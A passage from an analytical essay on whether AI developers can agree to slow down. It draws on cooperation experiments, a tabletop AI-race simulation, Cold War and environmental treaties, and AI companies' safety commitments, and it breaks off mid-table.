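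| What groups knew | First experiment: average chance of avoiding the loss | Later experiment: groups that reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold | 90% | 64% |
| A wide range throughout | 42% | 28% |
| A wide range, then a moderately precise warning | 38% | 28% |
| A wide range, then a precise warning | 61% | 36% |

In the first experiment, the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The probability of avoiding the loss also rose, from 42% to 61%, but this could be due to chance, since there were only ten groups of each type. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten gave the $132 that would have made them safe, although this would have cost each player just $22 over the whole game.

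The later experiment shows why a late warning may not be enough. A group that had contributed 50 tokens by half-time while aiming for 100 could reach 150 only if every member gave the maximum in every remaining round. The size of the target mattered as well as the timing. All the groups that knew they needed 100 tokens succeeded, but only 64% did among those that knew from the start that they needed 150, three-quarters of everything they had. Better measurement of AI risks could therefore reveal a problem that requires more sacrifice than developers will jointly make, particularly if they learn of it late.

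### Talking, promising and punishing

Communication is among the most reliable aids to cooperation. *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), covered six decades of experiments with nearly 230,000 participants. Of the features it examined, communication and sanctions (here, both rewards and punishments) increased cooperation most. It found inconsistent evidence that group size affects cooperation. This gives some reason to doubt the implication of several race models that each extra developer makes restraint harder, although most of these experiments did not involve a race.

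Communication does not always produce cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups could all exchange proposals and pledges, but those that did not know the threshold still failed. In a 2020 experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but did not persuade committed free riders to contribute. Diplomacy may therefore do more to keep willing developers cooperating than to convert one that intends to race.

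How reliable a pledge is depends on the incentives to keep it. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, because breaking a promise could cost them €15. Two of those 20 groups still failed, each because one person gave far less than promised. Groups that aimed exactly at the threshold had no margin for even one defector. An AI agreement would be safer if it could survive one member's cheating, for instance by setting its limits well below the level that worried its members.

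Pledges also go out of date. In Hurlstone and colleagues' online experiment, pledges made halfway through the game predicted what groups eventually gave, but pledges made at the start did not. Developers that make conditional commitments should therefore renew them when important new evidence about the danger appears.

The best summary of the evidence on punishment is *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 results. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations, so the average player who faced possible punishment cooperated more than about three-quarters of players who did not. Rewards raised it by 0.51, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Incentives worked better when they cost something to administer, perhaps because paying for them shows that whoever gives them is serious. It made no clear difference whether a central authority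 or the players themselves administered them. This suggests that AI developers could enforce an agreement among themselves without waiting for a world regulator. But they could punish only the cheating they detected, and developers can hide much of their work.

### A role-play of the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games, totalling nearly 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to twelve players, including employees of AI companies, insurers, think-tank staff and students. At least 39 games included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance.

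Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as imposing a regulation or blockading a port, and divides its research effort among projects that advance capabilities or safety. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

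When research was public, companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it in their own research until the end. They usually sided with their home governments. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. A long lead did not make the leader secure, because its rivals expected to lose their independence once it won. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a promise to respect other states' autonomy was often necessary for a good outcome.

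### When agreements formed and when they failed

Limited cooperation usually appeared in the middle of a game, when American companies set up joint safety projects or partnered with their government. The two governments often began serious negotiations only near the end, when radically transformative AI was close, and these talks usually failed. Hasty agreements often broke down, and some games ended with cyberattacks or fighting.

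Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Cooperation had the best prospects when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on a treaty with strong checks.

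In the games, pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often led to better outcomes. But no team that was ready to deploy such AI delayed because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players already cared about AI safety. Bostrom's late pause, just before full deployment, depends on a delay that these teams never chose. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because players have little reason to wait when a game is about to end.

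In some games, governments took strong steps on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals. American elections also disrupted agreements, especially when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, though much depended on how players chose to portray the new president. An early agreement may therefore need a budget, staff and legal force that outlast the officials who negotiated it.

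These patterns are useful for ideas about how agreements fail, but they are a poor guide to how often agreements fail. The three facilitators who supplied the observations also designed the game and helped write the paper. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they usually describe patterns as "common" or "frequent" without counting them. Some patterns also follow from the game's rules. For example, the designers made companies outpace governments unless governments acted first, so it is unsurprising that governments reacted late.

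The choice of players matters too. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 21 of the games were in Britain and none was in China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as careful about safety and consistent in its policy, but since they were mostly Western, this shows only how they imagine that government and is not evidence of what it would do.

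### How much carries over to AI developers

The finding most useful for AI is that people cooperate badly when they do not know where the danger begins. Players who faced an unknown threshold asked one another for the largest contributions but made the smallest. Further appeals for caution could likewise have little effect on AI developers who disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. Research that narrows this disagreement, for example by measuring how close models are to automating AI research, may help more.

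How precisely AI developers would need to know the danger threshold depends on their own losses and costs, so it would differ from the 10-chip range in which some groups in the experiment succeeded. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the widest range of possible thresholds at which cooperation can be stable equals the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the limit would rise from 15.8 chips to about 158, and cooperation could be stable even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. If expensive chips cost €0.60 instead of €1, the limit would be about 27 chips. Developers who fear a very large loss, or who would give up little by slowing down, could therefore cooperate with only a rough idea of where the danger lies. Cooperation also becomes easier if safeguards get cheaper, which raises the limit, or if developers measure the danger more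 precisely, which helps bring their uncertainty within it.

Better measurement helps less if there is no sharp line to find. The risk from AI may rise gradually with capability. In that case no single step causes the disaster, and each developer can tell itself that one more is harmless. Governments could agree on an artificial line, such as a test result that triggers a pause, but crossing it would bring no automatic penalty, so they would have to impose one. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for climate change, with measures such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty. Warnings about an unclear danger still have some value, since participants in earlier experiments cited by Hurlstone and colleagues cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

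The obvious weaknesses of the laboratory evidence are its small stakes and student volunteers. Players in Hurlstone and colleagues' first experiment took home about $20 on average, and nobody knows whether the head of a company worth a trillion dollars would behave the same way. The lack of a race between players is probably a more serious problem. A player who contributes to a common fund loses a few dollars, but does not lose customers, investors and military power to the others. In the race models, pacing is hard to sustain because it helps rivals get ahead. Players in the experiments also saw everyone's contributions as soon as a round ended. The lack of a race and this immediate visibility probably make cooperation look easier than it would be among AI developers.

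Developers have other advantages over the laboratory players, who were anonymous, had only a few minutes to reach an understanding and could not sign a contract. The heads of AI companies know one another, and they can negotiate for months, bring in outside assessors and ask governments to enforce what they agree.

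## What earlier agreements on dangerous technologies achieved

The scientists, officials and companies who negotiated over earlier dangerous technologies had months or years to settle terms, and they risked careers, profits and national security rather than the few dollars at stake in laboratory experiments. Their record is mixed. Biologists once stopped risky experiments simply because colleagues asked them to, and governments have almost eliminated the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the first plan to control atomic energy failed, the Soviet Union expanded a secret biological weapons programme while signing a treaty against such weapons, and aid for civilian nuclear power may have helped some countries move towards building nuclear weapons.

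### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some voiced concern at a conference in the summer of 1973, and in April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to decide what to do. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they published an open letter in *Science* on 26 July, asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The pause covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

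The conference met seven months later at Asilomar, in California, and concluded that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued such guidelines in 1976.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, yet both Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine report that researchers universally observed it. Complying took little sacrifice because the pause was short and left most of their work untouched. Berg adds that the public trusted the scientists because the warning came from those who most wanted to do the experiments, and that they settled the matter before lasting opposition could form. They also had a selfish reason to accept inconvenient rules, because outsiders might otherwise have written them.

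The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six cases somewhat similar to AI in which private actors restrained themselves with little government involvement. Such self-restraint seems more likely when the risk is obvious, the field is small, the government looks ready to step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it.

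Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was also just beginning. Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, a company built on that technique, opened in 1976. If Berg's group had acted two or three years later, it would have had to persuade investors as well as colleagues. Berg doubts that the same approach would work for newer disputes, partly because they involve economic self-interest.

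The danger turned out not to exist. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Katja Grace, who later argued for an AI pause, studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time, and that the conference appears to have improved laboratory safety in general. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers will stop when they lose little by it, but not that a pause can prevent a disaster. Berg thinks the public trusted scientists more afterwards, which would count against the worry that false alarms destroy credibility, but he helped organise the conference and is not a neutral judge.

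### The 1946 plans for atomic energy

In July 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy in a memorandum for President Roosevelt. He warned of an arms race and wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and begin negotiations. The United States did not approach the Soviet Union about international control until December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stalin then agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

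*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed in March 1946. The consultants did not believe that inspections alone could work, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be left defenceless if the system collapsed. The officials who passed on the report (State Department, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946) called it "a place to begin".

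Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen largely to please Congress, turned the report into a stricter proposal and presented it to the United Nations in June. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and started with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first destroy their atomic weapons, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that the veto stay. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council ended its chances.

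Much of the quarrel was about who would take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would disclose its resources early, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the Soviet Union to a player with only two cards, secrecy about its research and secrecy about its uranium. He said the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

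Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown American bomber crews where to find the Soviet plants. American officials had reason to fear disclosure too, because Soviet scientists had already learned from the US government's published account of its bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have satisfied one side without threatening the other.

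Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted agreement very much. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses documents from Stalin's files showing that he approved a public call for permanent international inspection in November 1946. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov had suggested it because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for lacking inspection. Forty years later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. A rival's public support for inspection can therefore mean very little.

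Many American officials expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. The senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had told the government in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, only about a year after that period ended, and the test still surprised most American planners. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a developer with a large lead would rather keep racing than let its rival draw level.

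An earlier start might have helped, since Bohr made the proposal before the crash programme and before the two countries fell out over Europe. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the strategic obstacles themselves weakened support in both countries and confused policymaking, and that better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet government willing to accept a junior role. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

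### The hotline and the partial test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. On 12 December the United States proposed a direct emergency link between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Line* (1963) on 20 June. The Stanley Center (2020) calls the agreement the first exception to a long stalemate in arms control.

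The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces it to efforts to prevent wars caused by accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. In April 1962, six months before the crisis, an American outline for a disarmament treaty included rapid communication between heads of government.

The US-Soviet hotline was easy to agree on because it needed only ordinary cable and radio circuits, neither side gave up a weapon, and each could check the line by sending a test message. Both leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and the two governments modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. In 2026 governments agreed on an incident channel for AI with a similar purpose.

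A ban on nuclear tests took much longer. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954, but talks between the nuclear powers repeatedly stalled over inspection. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Khrushchev often said three visits a year would be enough and regarded any more as spying. Members of Kennedy's government disagreed about how many visits they needed.

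Negotiators had also prepared a way round this dispute before the crisis. In August 1962 the United States and Britain gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva, two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning them only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviet Union rejected both, but in July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed in 12 days on a ban covering the same three environments. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

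The crisis probably changed the leaders' willingness to sign more than it changed the text they signed. Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive show that world opinion and allies were also pushing the American government towards a ban. These events support both sides of the argument about timing. Political support grew after a clear warning, as Carl Shulman expects, but early preparation also helped, because governments could choose from proposals that diplomats had already discussed.

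The 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. Gerber's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2023) notes that underground testing increased after the treaty. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries by making tests more expensive. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* counts 116 signatories, but France and China never signed, and both tested in the atmosphere for more than a decade afterward.

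Negotiators made the test ban easy to verify by exempting the kind of test that weapons designers could most easily switch to. Similarly, if an AI agreement limited only the largest training runs, developers might shift their effort to smaller runs and better algorithms.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed international limits in 1983. A framework treaty followed in 1985 but set no limits. The same year, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, credits this discovery with spurring governments to agree on controls in the Montreal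 Protocol in September 1987.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol covered only five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments then tightened it repeatedly. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out both groups, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they added other chemicals, including some that manufacturers had adopted as substitutes for CFCs.

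The parties to the Montreal Protocol could move so quickly partly because the treaty lets them bring forward the phase-out dates of chemicals it already covers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, these adjustments apply automatically to every country that has ratified the treaty. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify separately. An AI agreement could use the same division, with a technical body adjusting test thresholds every few months and governments ratifying only larger changes. This would partly answer the objection that rules written early soon go out of date.

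Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce and trade, and a committee handles countries that miss their targets. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, dates this procedure to 1992, five years after the agreement. The Protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join would have lost access to the main suppliers. The Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays for developing countries to switch to safer substances.

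Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail*, and the EPA expects the ozone layer to recover fully around the middle of this century.

No other case here combined as many parties with as clear a success as the Montreal Protocol, but the circumstances were favorable. A limited number of chemical companies made CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. Making more CFCs gave no country more military power. The damage also built up slowly enough for governments to start with a weak agreement and strengthen it over several years.

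### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) describes how American and Soviet negotiators then removed two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

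At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme while its diplomats were completing the text of the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, of which seven or eight could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the workforce at 25,000 to 32,000 people. Kenneth Alibek, a former senior official of the programme, put it at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

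An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but Western governments had no inside account until the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. The monitoring lag, the time between a party breaking an agreement and others discovering it, was therefore more than 14 years, counted from the date the treaty took effect. The violation continued after it was discovered. Western leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Talks on access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

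It would be wrong to conclude that the treaty caused the expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives other reasons, though the key Soviet documents remain secret. Soviet generals believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science lagged badly, and seems to have realized that the leadership would fund weapons more readily than medicines.

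Soviet officials also distrusted the American halt. Security officers told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, its leader complained that the tour was superficial. American intelligence had added to the distrust by using a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that a secret US programme continued, although Leitenberg concludes that these messages did not affect the Soviet decision. Inspections might have exposed Soviet cheating and also shown Moscow that the Americans had stopped. An AI developer that slows down has the same interest in letting its rivals see that it has.

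The ban may still have done some harm. According to Zilinskas, the programme's illegality led the Soviet government to classify it even more strictly than nuclear weapons. Very few officials knew about it, so few could question its cost or purpose. But the treaty also gave Western governments legal grounds to demand that the programme end, and Western aid later helped convert many of its civilian facilities.

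The Soviet programme also means that Berg's claim of universal compliance with the pause can only describe research that outsiders were able to see. Soviet scientists set out to use the same genetic techniques that Berg's group had asked researchers to handle with care. Critics have faulted the Asilomar organisers for ignoring biological warfare, and Berg replies that they had to concentrate on immediate laboratory risks.

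### Civilian nuclear assistance

President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Nuclear suppliers then helped other countries train scientists and build research and power reactors, usually in return for a promise not to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This arrangement did not always work. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

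In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether such cases formed a pattern, using data on more than 2,000 nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received more assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme later and to obtain a weapon, particularly if they also faced a security threat. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

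The difficulty is that countries do not receive assistance at random. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, and suppliers may favour allies in dangerous regions, which would have wanted weapons anyway. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because nobody can observe a government's secret intentions. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) challenged Fuhrmann's article, and Fuhrmann replied. Kroenig's research points to a narrower danger, the transfer of sensitive technology such as uranium enrichment plants.

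Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. Miller accepts that such programmes provide useful skills. But they also attract scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons project easier to discover, and they leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers that can cut it off.

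Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because Fuhrmann studied agreements to provide nuclear assistance, while Miller studied nuclear energy programmes, which some countries with agreements never built. The risk also looks larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Suppose that one country in 500 starts a weapons programme in a typical year, and that assistance triples this chance. Over ten years the risk would rise from about 2% to about 6%. Assistance would then be a serious cause of proliferation, even though about 94% of the countries that received it would not start a weapons programme over those ten years.

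The case suggests that AI developers should judge a joint safety project by the skills it passes on as well as by its purpose. Miller argues that a partner that depends on continuing help and accepts visitors is easier to watch and has more to lose by cheating.

### Timing, checking and the number of parties

| Case | First serious proposal | Agreement | State of the technology | Means of checking | Result |
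|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | Pause in July 1974, guidelines from 1975 | New, with no products | None during the pause | Open research complied, but the danger proved unreal |
| Atomic energy | 1944 | None | Proposed a year before the first bomb test | International ownership and inspection | Arms race |
| Hotline | 1962 | June 1963 | Ordinary cable and radio | Test messages | Lasting link, later modernised |
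| Partial test ban | 1954 | August 1963 | Large arsenals, including hydrogen bombs | Detection from abroad | Less fallout, more underground tests |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | September 1987 | Mature industry, with substitutes on the way | National reports, a compliance committee and trade limits | 98% of the chemicals phased out |
| Biological weapons | 1968 | April 1972 | Old weapons, with genetic engineering about to arrive | None | Secret Soviet expansion |
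| Civilian nuclear aid | 1953 | Many separate agreements, mostly from 1955 | First power reactors | International safeguards | Disputed effect on proliferation |

The success of these efforts depended more on how much the parties had to give up at the time than on how early they started. Bohr made his proposal before the atomic bomb existed, and it led to nothing, while the Montreal Protocol succeeded even though companies had been selling CFCs for decades. Biologists gave up a few months of certain experiments, and chemical companies could sell other chemicals, but Stalin would have had to leave the United States as the only country that knew how to build a bomb. Timing still matters because the amount parties must give up changes. Recombinant DNA soon attracted investors, and genetic engineering made biological weapons more tempting just as governments were banning them.

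Some agreements did not need formal inspection. A country gains nothing by cheating on a hotline agreement, and it could not secretly explode a large bomb in the atmosphere. Agreements had the most trouble where cheating was both valuable and easy to hide, as with biological weapons. Cheating on an agreement to pace AI development would also be valuable and easy to hide, so such an agreement would probably need better checks than most of the earlier ones had.

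The number of countries that joined an agreement mattered less than how close the countries outside it were to the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate French and Chinese nuclear tests because France and China were far behind. American AI developers have a much smaller lead, since the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public models. The Montreal Protocol shows that nearly 200 countries can take part if joining brings funding and staying out means losing trade. It also shows the value of starting with the most important countries and bringing in the others later.

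### What six cases cannot prove

Writers return to these cases because they are famous, unlike most agreements. *3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail* cites a 2022 analysis that found most treaties had not produced their intended effects, so a list that includes the Montreal Protocol probably makes treaties look more effective than they are. Attempts that never reached a public proposal leave little record.

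The cases are not independent either. The atomic energy plans, the two agreements of 1963 and the Biological Weapons Convention all belong to the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The convention also overlaps with the recombinant DNA pause, since both concern biology in the early 1970s. Each case also happened only once, so there is no way to check, for example, whether the 1963 test ban would have come about without the Cuban missile crisis.

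With only six cases, it is easy to find a pattern by accident. If each case is counted as a success or a failure, a yes-or-no feature as random as a coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all six results or being their exact opposite. Among 30 such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 61%. Zaidi and Dafoe warn of the same problem in their study of atomic energy, which they treat as roughly a single observation. They advise readers to learn less from the outcome than from how officials formed beliefs and responded to information. The dispute over who should disclose first is useful in this sense because American and Chinese negotiators could face it again, regardless of how the Baruch Plan turned out.

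### Where AI differs

Governments owned the atomic programmes of the 1940s and could have closed them by order. Private companies build most frontier AI and earn large revenues from it, so a government that signs an agreement must also bind its own companies. Private companies also made CFCs, but under the Montreal Protocol they could still sell substitutes. A company that slows down its AI research may have no substitute to sell. Zaidi and Dafoe note that what countries would give up also differs. Additional warheads add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any nuclear attack, but nobody has identified a level at which more capable AI stops being useful.

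Trained AI models are also far easier to reproduce than nuclear weapons or CFCs. A country that wanted a bomb needed uranium and large plants, and a CFC producer had to ship a physical product. Anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost, and inspectors cannot count the copies. Training a new frontier model still takes many specialised chips, so controlling scarce materials, as nuclear agreements do, is better suited to limiting the training of models than their spread.

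Some differences from 1946 favour cooperation on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than those of 1946 did, and that their interests were less directly opposed. Their judgement about interests is probably too hopeful now, because American controls on chip exports to China began in 2022.

Speed may be the largest difference. Governments took just over nine months to get from the Cuban missile crisis to signing the test ban, even with a draft ready. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the effective computation available for training grows ninefold, or about fivefold in nine months. At the doubled rate, it would grow 27-fold in the same nine months. Governments that waited for a crisis and then negotiated as quickly as they did in 1963 could end up limiting systems that were already several generations old.

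## What AI companies promised and what they did

AI companies can bind themselves faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, and they have made public promises about safety since at least 2018. Some of these promises require almost no sacrifice, while others would require a company to stop work or give up its lead. The companies were competing with each other throughout, so their record of keeping these promises is more direct evidence of how frontier developers behave than laboratory games or Cold War treaties are.

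### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in the last stages of AGI development. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting that project. It planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

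Such a promise could make a race safer if rivals believed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close runner-up pushes the leader to cut precautions. A leader that expects the runner-up to stop competing can use its lead to work on safety.

The trigger is too vague to give rivals that confidence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of competition law, notes that OpenAI never defined a value-aligned project or said how close to AGI it would have to be. Outsiders therefore could not show that OpenAI had broken the promise. OpenAI would also have to conclude that a competitor was ahead and trustworthy, which its investors and staff would have strong reasons to dispute.

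In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published new principles without this clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement covers more potential partners than the old clause, but OpenAI no longer promises to stop competing with any of them. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) also noted the omission.

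Altman did not say whether the principles replace the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But that month, OpenAI (2026) described the new principles as the guide to its work and public policy. Altman had promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why the clause was missing.

### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

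In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft and to report publicly on what their models could do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point on an indicator if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it did what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

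The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps promote them. Nine showed that they shared safety information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies.) This matters for any slowdown because a leading company whose model can be stolen has a smaller lead than it thinks.

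These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company with good security may have kept quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because some companies would have tested their models and published the results anyway. The White House had not set up a way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making each commitment, companies report what they have done to meet it.

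Companies made more demanding commitments at the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), 20 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and publish safety policies. In extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those levels. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a policy, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Publishing a policy costs a company little, so cost alone cannot explain why so many did not.

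### How a safety policy turns a test into a promise

A company safety policy is a set of conditional commitments. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must add specified safeguards. The strictest policies require the company to stop training or deployment until the safeguards are ready.

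*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, apparently for the policy it had before February 2026. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54% overall, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

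Companies that did well on the White House commitments did not always do well on this assessment. The last column below covers one part of it, risk governance, which includes who makes safety decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them.

| Company | White House commitments | Risk governance in safety policy |
|---|---|---|
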